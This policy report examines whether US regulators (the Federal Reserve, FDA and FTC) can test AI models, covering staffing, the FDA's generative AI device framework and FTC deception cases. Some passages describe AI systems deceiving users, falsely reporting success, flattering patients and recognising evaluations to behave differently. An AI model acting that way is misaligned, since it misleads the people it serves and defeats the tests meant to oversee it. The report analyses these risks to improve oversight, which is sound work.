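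The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has 38 individual entries, 21 of them from the division that supervises banks. One system looks for irregular patterns in the information that firms submit, another helps sort community banks by risk, and a third finds documents for examiners. None of the 38 tests a model that a bank uses. The closest is a planned tool that would search transcripts of earnings calls for mentions of generative AI.

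The inventory does show that the Federal Reserve has people with statistical skills. Its staff built 21 of the 23 systems for which the inventory gives an origin. Across government, by contrast, Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave this information. Federal Reserve staff who can estimate which banks are likely to get into trouble could also calculate failure rates for AI models.

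The Federal Reserve Board appears to have much less experience with generative AI, which accounts for only two of the 38 entries in its inventory. One transcribes and redacts body-camera footage for the inspector general, and the other is a vendor's assistant that answers employees' questions about their benefits. More than 1,000 people at the Board also use chatbots for drafting and coding, which the Board reports separately as routine use. The inventory covers only the Board in Washington, so it could miss a test carried out at the regional Reserve Banks, where many of the system's bank examiners work.

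The best overview of the other financial regulators is *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025), a report on seven federal regulators by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It found that the Federal Reserve and the SEC had the most activities using AI in December 2024, and that the OCC had not published an inventory by February 2025. Officials at all seven said they were not using generative AI for supervision or market oversight. Some planned to, and this may well have changed since. The OCC, for example, planned to use it to help examiners find relevant guidance and assess banks' documents, which again is adopting AI rather than testing it.

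An agency's policy on adopting AI can hinder testing. According to the audit, the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, had barred employees from using certain public AI tools on its equipment. This may have been sensible for security, but it would have prevented an examiner from opening one of those tools on a work computer to see what it told the public.

An agency that buys a model as an ordinary customer can also lose access to it. Government Executive found Anthropic's Claude in 25 inventory entries, mostly at the State Department and HHS. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. A regulator that had relied on its own subscription to examine Claude would have lost access for reasons unrelated to its work.

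Gray (2025), the FTC's chief AI officer, wrote in *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* that the agency would draw on expertise at OMB and the General Services Administration to help it adopt AI. The plan deals with internal tools, so the FTC's investigators may have skills that it does not cover. Even so, an agency that seeks outside help with adopting AI probably has few specialists to spare for testing frontier models, which is harder.

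### What the staffing data record

Federal personnel records classify employees by occupation, so a data scientist who knows how to get a language model to reveal deceptive behaviour has the same job code as one who builds fraud detectors or maintains a database. Staffing data would be a better guide to agencies' skills than AI inventories if they recorded these differences.

Brookings identified more than 56,000 technical job listings posted by the federal government since 2016. Just over 1,600 of them, or slightly under 3%, mentioned AI capabilities. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, when there were 318 such listings.

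These figures are hard to convert into a number of people. An advertisement may lead to several hires or none, and Brookings found that some recent postings for jobs promoting AI adoption did not mention AI. But the AI jobs that the Biden administration wanted to fill included managing projects, training colleagues and understanding the law on AI misuse. Probably far fewer people in government can test a frontier model than the 1,600 listings suggest, and the listings do not show how many of those people work for regulators.

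Many of the specialists were also new when the second Trump administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025. The Biden administration had started a hiring drive after its October 2023 executive order on AI. It expected to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more over the following year. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which can last up to three years at some agencies. At least a quarter of the AI listings in the Brookings data date from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them would still have been on probation. Brookings could not establish how many of them left. The cuts also reached the government's own technology teams, the U.S. Digital Service and 18F, which no longer exists.

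An AI inventory cannot substitute for staffing data, because a new entry can be a sign that an agency has lost people. NIH's headcount fell by more than 4,000, to roughly 17,000, over about a year in which its AI uses rose from 82 to 124. FedScoop found two pilots at HHS's civil rights office, one using ChatGPT, that were meant to address "staffing shortages".

Recruitment has since slowed. Brookings counted only 160 listings for full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. The administration has meanwhile announced the U.S. Tech Force, which is meant to bring in people from industry and elsewhere for two years.

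Short appointments suit testing in some ways, because the methods change quickly and recent experience at an AI laboratory is valuable. Brookings argues that they work best alongside permanent staff, who can keep the knowledge in government after each group leaves. It also warns about conflicts of interest when people move directly between government and industry. These conflicts would be more serious at a regulator than at most agencies, because a tester might examine a model made by a former employer or its competitor, then return to that employer.

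Agencies already use faster hiring procedures for about a third of AI job listings, compared with 17% of other technical listings. Faster hiring does not raise pay, which Brookings lists among the main barriers, along with limited prospects for promotion. The SEC and the bank supervisors can set their own pay scales, so they should be at less of a disadvantage than the FDA or the FTC. But anyone able to test a frontier model can also work for the company that built it, which can offer stock as well as a salary.

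Training existing staff is the main alternative, and GAO found that financial regulators had been doing this, as well as setting up working groups and exchanging information with foreign supervisors. Three private-sector organisations told GAO that supervisors without experience of AI might burden firms with unwarranted examinations. The opposite mistake seems at least as likely, since an inexperienced examiner may not notice that a company's test was too small or that its model had detected that it was being tested. GAO does not mention practice in testing a model among the steps regulators have taken to learn about AI.

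### What would count as evidence of testing capacity

A published evaluation would be the most convincing evidence of an agency's skills. Readers of a study like UK AISI's on sabotage can judge whether the team was competent, and other researchers can look for mistakes. A named team without published work is weaker evidence, but its members' backgrounds would at least show whether they had tested models before.

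An agency's computing budget is mainly useful for detecting larger tests. The cost of testing a chatbot in short conversations could go unnoticed in any agency's general technology spending, but repeated tests of AI agents would be easier to spot in budgets or contracts.

An access agreement with a developer would show that an agency could get more than the public product, though how much more would depend on the terms.

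Little of this information is public for the sectoral regulators. The Federal Reserve's inventory contains none of it, and OMB does not ask agencies for it. Brookings gives one relevant budget figure, but it is for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), which received $10 million from a federal fund for modernising technology. The same fund gave the State Department $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy.

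Agencies may have more capacity than they disclose. Investigators have good reasons not to announce which chatbots they are examining, and developers usually want the terms of access kept confidential. But a secret testing team is less plausible than a secret test, because an agency normally has to advertise for the team's members. Regulators could publish a testing team's size, its annual budget and the number of models it had tested without naming any company. OMB could collect these figures by adding a few fields to the inventory, starting with whether the agency has tested any AI model that it does not use.

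## How the FDA judges a manufacturer's evidence on generative AI devices

FDA reviewers can keep a product off the market, but they usually base that decision on tests the manufacturer designed and ran.

The FDA judges the device, not the language model inside it. Its August 2026 discussion paper says the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

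### What reviewers saw in the UpDoc case

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how the FDA currently handles a product containing a language model. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and the company announced this in June 2026, describing UpDoc as the first such medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But an HHS spokesperson later told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none enabled by generative AI.

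Both statements can be true if the FDA cleared UpDoc, which contains a language model, but does not count it as a generative AI device. Before an advisory meeting in 2024, the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", DataGuidance reported. In UpDoc, a clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and a fixed algorithm calculates each instruction from those settings. The language model only handles the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. This is the likeliest explanation, but it is an inference from the definition, and the spokesperson may have overlooked UpDoc.

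There is little published evidence on how the conversational part of the UpDoc app behaves. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model and lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company did submit studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, along with a risk analysis and software test protocols. Those protocols may well have covered conversations, but the summary gives no failure rate for conversations.

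Keeping the dose calculation separate from the language model removes the most obvious danger, but some risk remains. Patients can report their blood glucose by voice or text. If the model recorded 210 when the patient said 110, the algorithm would work correctly and still produce the wrong dose. The model might also give bad advice that involves no calculation, such as telling a patient that a missed dose doesn't matter.

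The FDA also approved a list of future changes that UpDoc can make without a new submission. One is to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, which the plan treats as an improvement to the user interface. A language model may understand symptoms less well in one language than in another, so adding a language could affect safety more than it would in a conventional app. UpDoc must pass all its software tests after every change, but the reassurance this gives depends on how many of the tests are conversations in the new language.

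### The status of the discussion paper

The August 2026 discussion paper is the best guide to the FDA's thinking on devices that rely more heavily on generative AI. It contains 26 questions for the public and is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations for evidence in future submissions.

The paper followed two meetings of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee. At the first, in November 2024, participants sometimes disagreed over whether the FDA should be involved at all, RAPS reported. The second, a year later, dealt with mental health, and was where William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive.

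Formal guidance could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance coming years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as accepting the first plans for pre-approved changes in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. Manufacturers may therefore learn more about what the FDA will accept from clearances like UpDoc's than from the discussion paper on generative AI.

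### Placing an insulin chatbot on the risk grid

Suppose a manufacturer builds a chatbot on a frontier model. Patients with type 2 diabetes tell it their glucose readings and ask how much insulin to take, and the model chooses the dose itself.

The FDA would first place the chatbot on a grid with two axes. One axis covers what the device does and how independently it acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing any action, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis rates the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

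The insulin chatbot directs an action, and too much insulin can kill, so it belongs near the severe end of the second axis. The FDA's examples place advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid and advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on it. The manufacturer could not lower the chatbot's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its answers. If the chatbot also controlled an insulin pump, it would move further along the first axis.

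A conversation is harder to classify than a single answer because a patient might begin by asking what insulin does and end by asking how many units to take tonight. The FDA would judge a conversational device on realistic conversations, including how they develop. It also counts unnecessary alarm as a harm. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), sending people to hospital too readily can cause anxiety, waste resources and reduce trust over time.

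A manufacturer cannot yet tell from the grid how much evidence it needs. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified the level of scrutiny for each part of the grid or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes. So the manufacturer knows that its chatbot is high-risk but not how many test conversations would be enough.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA compares its approach to the way doctors qualify. Medical boards examine a doctor's general competence rather than every possible case, and supervisors then watch the doctor practise. The FDA would similarly start with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard tests without patients. The manufacturer would test the finished device, including its instructions and filters, because a foundation model's scores may not carry over to a product built on it.

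Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA is considering. The manufacturer would choose the ones relevant to its device. The last column gives illustrative failures for the insulin chatbot.

| Element | What the tests would examine | A failure by the insulin chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Speed of escalation, false reassurance and excessive alarm | It tells a shaky, confused patient to wait |
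| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing too much | It gives a dose to a patient with type 1 diabetes who pleads for one |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence on uncertain or outdated matters | It gives a firm dose when the readings conflict |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions and special populations | It ignores a steroid that raises blood glucose |
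| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and hasty conclusions | It doesn't ask whether the patient has eaten |
| Quantitative analysis | Dose calculations, unit conversions and implausible values | It confuses the two common units for blood glucose |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, coercive language and users' overreliance | It explains the dose in terms the patient can't follow |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | It changes the dose when the patient rewords the question |
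| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | It misunderstands speakers of one dialect more often |
| Agentic competence, where relevant | Planning within limits, recognising tool errors and seeking human approval | It uses last week's readings after failing to fetch today's |

Manufacturers would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and independent experts would grade the answers. The FDA would allow a language model to act as the expert, and would likewise expect it to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. An independent grader can still be inaccurate, as UK AISI's false alarms showed.

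Choosing the pass marks may be the hardest part. Lenz (2026) complains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should define the design requirements that determine the pass marks. A manufacturer could test every relevant element and still set a pass mark that allows too many dangerous answers.

### What the ten elements would miss

None of the ten elements is specifically about model deception, but several would detect some of its effects. A chatbot that played down a dangerous reading to please the patient would fail the test for false reassurance. A chatbot that hid a failed lookup might fail the agentic test if the graders compared its answer with the tool's output.

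The results would usually look the same whether the chatbot had made an error or deceived the patient. The difference matters to a reviewer deciding how far to trust the rest of the results. An arithmetic error suggests that the chatbot will get similar sums wrong. If the chatbot misleads patients because its developer trained it to earn good ratings, it may do so on any subject where the truth is unwelcome. To tell error from deception within the existing elements, the manufacturer would have to plan paired conversations, one with a patient who badly wants reassurance and one with a patient who asks neutrally.

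Robustness tests could make a deceptive chatbot look better, because one that always tells patients a missed dose is harmless would be consistent across repeated runs and rewordings of the question.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger omission, because it affects how far reviewers can rely on every other result. Standard benchmarks may make models more likely to recognise a test. The law firm WSGR explains that the FDA uses the term for tests that are well defined, published and reusable, although manufacturers could also develop their own. Common tests would let reviewers compare devices, but developers may train later models on the published questions. The FDA acknowledges this problem and asks whether outside organisations could keep some test data secret. Secrecy would prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the model could still recognise a neat patient description as a test question.

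A model is unlikely to identify routine questions about insulin as a test, but it might identify attempts to manipulate it as one. A reviewer could ask the manufacturer how often the model mentioned being tested and whether its advice changed when it did. The manufacturer may not know, because a company that licenses a model does not always see its full reasoning.

### Confirmation with patients and clinicians

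Benchmarking cannot fully show how a device will perform in a clinic, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". It lists five methods for this, roughly in order of rigour. Some would expose deception or evaluation awareness much better than others.

In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer gives the device real inputs from past patients. These inputs would give the chatbot fewer signs that it is being tested than invented cases would. But the patients wrote their messages before the test, so the manufacturer could not see how they would have responded to the chatbot's advice.

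In shadow deployment, the manufacturer runs the device alongside normal care and records its outputs without showing them to patients or clinicians. This suits a device that reads scans, because the next scan does not depend on what the device wrote about the last one. In a conversation, what a person says next depends on the chatbot's earlier answers, so the manufacturer could record what the chatbot would have said at each point, but not how its answers would have changed the rest of the conversation.

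Actors playing patients can hold full conversations with the chatbot. An actor could hide a missed dose, mention it later and press the chatbot to agree that it was harmless. This method gives testers more control than the other four over the situations that might prompt deception. But it is slow, so the manufacturer would probably have too few conversations to rule out rare failures.

Clinicians can also judge the device's answers in real cases, sometimes without knowing where the answers came from. They would be good at spotting a bad dose, but less likely to spot a false statement about the patient's readings unless they had the readings in front of them.

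The most demanding method is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, in which people use the device and researchers follow what happens. Because the chatbot would be in real use, whether it could recognise a test would matter much less. But a trial that measures patients' average glucose could show a clear benefit while missing a rare, dangerous lie. The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

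The right comparison for a device is also unsettled. WSGR reports that the FDA might compare it with a panel of clinicians, with typical clinical performance, or with the care patients would otherwise receive. If the alternative is waiting two months for an appointment, patients might benefit from a device that makes more mistakes than a specialist, but reviewers would still need to know how bad those mistakes could be.

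### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. It describes three ways the manufacturer could monitor a device: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looking for signs that performance is getting worse.

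Innolitics strongly favours this trade and has lobbied the FDA for it since 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues as patients and models change. Innolitics has an obvious commercial interest, but its argument is a good one for products whose underlying model may change without the manufacturer's involvement. Monitoring also examines the chatbot in real use, which largely avoids evaluation awareness.

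Rare failures would still be hard to find. If clinicians reviewed 500 random conversations a month, they would see a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations about once every 20 months. Reviewers could look more closely at conversations about low glucose or missed doses. Complaints would add little, because patients who have been deceived don't know that there is anything to report.

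The FDA might also give up premarket powers it already has in exchange for monitoring powers it may lack. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals appear to fit within existing processes, while the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. The FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices before but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it. Industry may not accept the monitoring either. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, industry groups opposed universal requirements, Healthcare Dive reported.

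The agency is already trying something similar on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

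Utah's approach puts a person between the AI and the patient while the evidence is weakest, which neither benchmarking nor later monitoring does, but its samples are small. A hundred correct prescriptions are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%. Those error rates may be acceptable for acne creams but would be far too high for insulin if the errors were dangerous. The FDA could loosen supervision gradually, as Utah does, but would need many more patients at each stage. Physicians would also need to see the AI's conversations with patients, because a prescription can look reasonable even when the AI has misreported what the patient said.

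### A confidential file on the underlying model

Manufacturers that license a model often cannot answer reviewers' questions about it. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could submit a confidential file directly to the agency. With the developer's permission, manufacturers could then refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the files the FDA uses for drug ingredients. The maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company.

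The FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, guardrails and commitments to give notice of updates. Innolitics' summary of the list does not mention deception or evaluation awareness. Developers such as Anthropic already publish some results on both, so the FDA could ask for them without creating a new test. A reviewer would then at least know whether the insulin chatbot's underlying model tended to recognise when it was being tested.

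The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe. Developers would not have to submit a file. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose", and a developer whose model had performed badly would have even less incentive to do so.

### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, offering a wide range of conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One disagreement is over who should be responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they think the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a persuasive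 argument against holding doctors responsible, since few of them could run thousands of test conversations. But it leaves open how to divide responsibility between the device manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, who may each know only part of what reviewers need.

Business groups object more to how the FDA would test and classify devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues against testing for general "competency", a term it thinks implies that a system has human-like abilities. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber's caution has some support. A doctor who can calculate one insulin dose can usually calculate a similar one, but language models are less consistent across related questions, as Kelly and colleagues found. Task-specific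 tests would not remove this unreliability, but they would discourage manufacturers from claiming more than they had tested.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria for the grid, so that different manufacturers place similar devices in the same position. It worries that companies might design products around the grid's boundaries if a small change in position brought much heavier requirements. This concern seems reasonable, because a manufacturer could reword a chatbot's instructions as "options to consider" without making patients less likely to follow them.

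The dispute is sharper over devices that patients use directly. The FDA may treat these as riskier because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber says the agency should not presume that they are riskier, and contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The insulin chatbot would be high-risk on either view. The dispute matters more for milder products, such as a chatbot that explains test results before an appointment.

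After the 2024 advisory meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had sufficient powers over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The advocacy group Public Citizen called for stricter oversight than current rules require.

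### Who would review the evidence

The FDA would have to judge this evidence with fewer people. It lost more than 4,400 staff, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. The device center has stopped publishing its headcount, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those people reviewed devices. Its digital health office, which wrote the discussion paper, also lost leaders. New reviewers take two to three years to train.

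Despite these losses, the FDA met its review targets. This is fair evidence that the agency can still handle its ordinary workload, but it does not show how closely reviewers examined the tests. If, as HHS says, the FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device, we can also learn almost nothing from it about how the agency reviews such devices.

A very small team can judge a manufacturer's test results, so the FDA's total number of staff may matter less than whether a few particular people have stayed. The agency has long employed clinicians and statisticians. It is most likely to be short of people who understand language models, and it could lose that expertise with only a few resignations.

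The device center has scientists who work on testing generative AI. At the 2024 advisory meeting, one of them, Aldo Badano, described three strategies: benchmarking, evaluation by experts and evaluation by other models. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) uses a similar classification to weigh rigour against practicality and scale. The FDA's AI inventory may not show this kind of research.

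Slides by Badano and Victor Garcia, published by the FDA, describe research at the center's laboratories on whether AI-written medical reports are accurate. The method would check whether the findings in an AI's report also appear in a reference report. It could soon be useful, since two companies are developing tools that draft chest X-ray reports, and both tools have the FDA's "breakthrough" designation.

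The comparison described in the slides would catch findings that the AI had invented. Catching omissions would require checking whether each finding in the reference report also appears in the AI's report. A test for deception would need a further step, such as changing what the AI had to gain from leaving a finding out. Scientists who can build the first comparison could probably build the other tests, and could also rerun a few hundred of a manufacturer's test conversations. But in its discussion paper, the FDA leaves the testing to manufacturers and asks whether qualified outside organisations could do part of it.

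## How the FTC investigates companies' claims and chatbots' conduct

A company can release a chatbot without showing the FTC any evidence about it. Unlike the FDA, which can wait for a manufacturer to submit its tests, the FTC has to decide whom to investigate, usually after something has gone wrong, and then obtain the evidence. A legal test of the company's conduct, not the model's, determines what the FTC needs to prove.

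### The legal test of deception

The FTC still defines deception as it did in its 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or act is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If the company aimed the product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. A statement, omission or act is material if it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it.

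The FTC can challenge a false advertisement without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the claim. This makes its job easier than testing a model for deception, where the tester has to show that false output serves a goal.

Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore win a case by proving either that the claim was false, which often requires a measurement, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it, which may require only the company's files.

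### A truthful company with a deceptive model

An AI assistant can deceive a customer even when its developer has told her the truth about it. Suppose a developer warns customers that its assistant sometimes misreports its own work. A customer asks the assistant to cancel her gym membership, and the cancellation fails. Because its training rewarded reports of success, the assistant tells her that the membership is cancelled, and she keeps paying for months.

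The FTC could argue that the assistant's message was a statement by the developer, much as a shop is responsible for what its sales staff tell customers. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that sells something for its owner, like the brokerage chatbot that leaves out a fee, than for a general assistant that gets an errand wrong. The developer's warning would not decide the case on its own, because the FTC has long held that small print does not correct a false impression. But a prominent, specific warning would make it harder to argue that the developer misled anyone.

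The ban on unfair practices might work better, since it does not depend on what the developer told people. Whether the false reports do enough unavoidable harm to count as unfair depends largely on how often the assistant reports a success that didn't happen, how much this costs people, and how many of them notice in time. A behavioural evaluation could measure how often the false reports occur. Complaints probably could not, since someone who thinks her membership has ended has no reason to complain.

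Other false statements may not mislead a reasonable person. In November 2026, the law professor Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that one character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and that a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde replied "I am quite human, I assure you". An adult who chooses to chat with Oscar Wilde is unlikely to be fooled. A lonely 13-year-old talking to an invented friend might be, and if the company aimed the product at children, the FTC could judge the answer from that child's viewpoint. These answers are also weak evidence of model deception, because the model may just have been playing its part.

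### A company that calls a failed model safe

Suppose a developer advertises its model as "tested and safe for health questions" when its own tests show that the model often gives dangerous medical advice. Even if that advice is mistaken rather than deceptive, the company's claim is false, and it matters to anyone choosing a chatbot for health questions. The FTC could prove its case by comparing the advertisement with the test report, without testing the model itself.

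The FTC has a weaker case when a company's claim is vague. The word "safe" by itself is close to the general boasting that courts tend to treat as opinion. The FTC also has much less basis for a case if the developer never releases the model. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did badly in safety tests.

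The FTC has brought similar cases over data security. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes two from December 2025. Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, advertised "security-first" services, and hackers later stole $186 million from its customers. The FTC alleged that the company had not used secure coding practices and had no process for handling reports of vulnerabilities. Illuminate Education told schools that it protected their data "like it's our own". According to the FTC, for more than a year it had not fixed problems that its own vendors had identified. The FTC based both cases on the gap between what the company promised and what it did. A safety claim about an AI model could be misleading in the same way if the company had ignored its own testers.

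On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the FTC more promises to check by signing a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that voluntary safety statements could become evidence under consumer protection law. This is plausible, but it perversely puts developers that disclose more at greater risk. If a developer publishes hundreds of pages about its model's faults and its own precautions, the FTC can compare all of them with its conduct. A developer that publishes almost nothing is harder to accuse of deception, although it may be selling a worse model.

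### What the FTC measured in its AI cases

Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the FTC concluded several cases against companies that had exaggerated what their AI could do. The companies were small firms rather than frontier developers, but the cases show the kind of evidence the agency relies on.

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which would supposedly produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer. Because the FTC alleged a lack of testing, it did not need to measure the chatbot's error rate itself. This approach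 works well against a company that has never tested its product, but it does not show how the product behaves.

Measurement mattered most in the case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as nearly 99% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively and was no more accurate than a coin flip. When it announced the case in April 2025, the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, which suggests that its own staff did not produce the figure.

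One FTC employee could easily have made this measurement and refuted the claim in an afternoon, using 20 texts of known origin. A detector that was 99% accurate would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of making seven or more mistakes in 20 texts, while one that was 53% accurate would have about a nine-in-ten chance. Rare misconduct is much harder to measure, since ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A frontier model is more likely to fail rarely than half the time, so the FTC's success against Workado is poor evidence that it could test one.

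In March 2026, the FTC settled with Air AI, which had claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives and help business owners make a lot of money. The settlement banned the defendants from marketing business opportunities and imposed an $18 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because they could not pay. The central allegation was that customers had not earned the promised profits or even recovered what they had paid, so evidence about customers' money mattered much more than how well the AI handled phone calls. The same is true of FBA Machine and Ascend Ecom, two schemes that sold supposedly AI-powered online shops and allegedly took more than $15 million and at least $25 million from consumers, respectively. Such a scheme would be fraudulent even if its software didn't use AI.

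The FTC's case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, was the closest it came to objecting to a model's own output. In 2024, the agency alleged that some subscribers had used the service to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Its complaint argued that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive, and that generating reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy was unfair. Again, the FTC's main figure was a count of outputs, which did not measure how many of the reviews were false or how many shoppers had read them.

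Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. In testimony explaining the decision, the agency said it had previously used the first theory only where a company knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use its product to break the law, which the complaint did not allege. On unfairness, it said the complaint did not support the claim that injury was likely and did not account for obvious benefits.

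The reversal protects developers whose models can produce falsehoods but who have no particular reason to expect misuse. It also makes testing more valuable in the remaining cases. After Rytr, an FTC lawyer who wants to call a chatbot's behaviour unfair will need evidence of likely injury, and a well-designed evaluation is one of the few ways to get it before many people are harmed. Internal test results could also help show what a developer knew, since a developer with a report showing that its model often misleads customers will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know.

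### The companion chatbot orders

The FTC can also study how products behave without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies evaluate their chatbots' safety, how they limit harm to children and teenagers, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

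Seven months later, the FTC told the Senate that the study was still under way and gave no findings. Such studies are slow; an earlier one, on AI companies' partnerships with cloud providers, began in January 2024 and led to the FTC (2025) staff report a year later. Even a finished report on companion chatbots would probably rest largely on the companies' descriptions of their own tests, because these are what the FTC asked for. The answers might still be valuable, because they could reveal differences that outsiders could not easily discover, such as one company running thousands of simulated conversations with teenagers and another running none.

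Others have been testing these products directly, using only ordinary accounts. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors posed as teenagers to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The FTC could do the same, since its investigators have long posed as customers. It could also demand Meta's results, which would supplement the rivals' tests of their own products. Meta has a commercial interest in finding faults in competing products, so the FTC would want to rerun at least some of the conversations.

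Small tests of this kind can disprove an absolute promise. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT with four linked parent accounts, two of which received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. If a company had promised that parents would always receive a warning, the two failures would still disprove that. If it had promised only to "help parents stay informed", the FTC would need a much more precise estimate of the failure rate.

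The same article reports that Character.AI, one of the services covered by the 2025 orders, is for sale in bankruptcy. One bidder would pay $10 million for the app and the records of users' conversations. A public bankruptcy filing includes one exchange in which a researcher pretended to be 12 and the chatbot gave the assurance that "no one can see us". Such chat histories are among the best evidence of how a chatbot treated real children, and the company holding them may change owners before the FTC publishes anything.

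### The inquiry into AI laboratories

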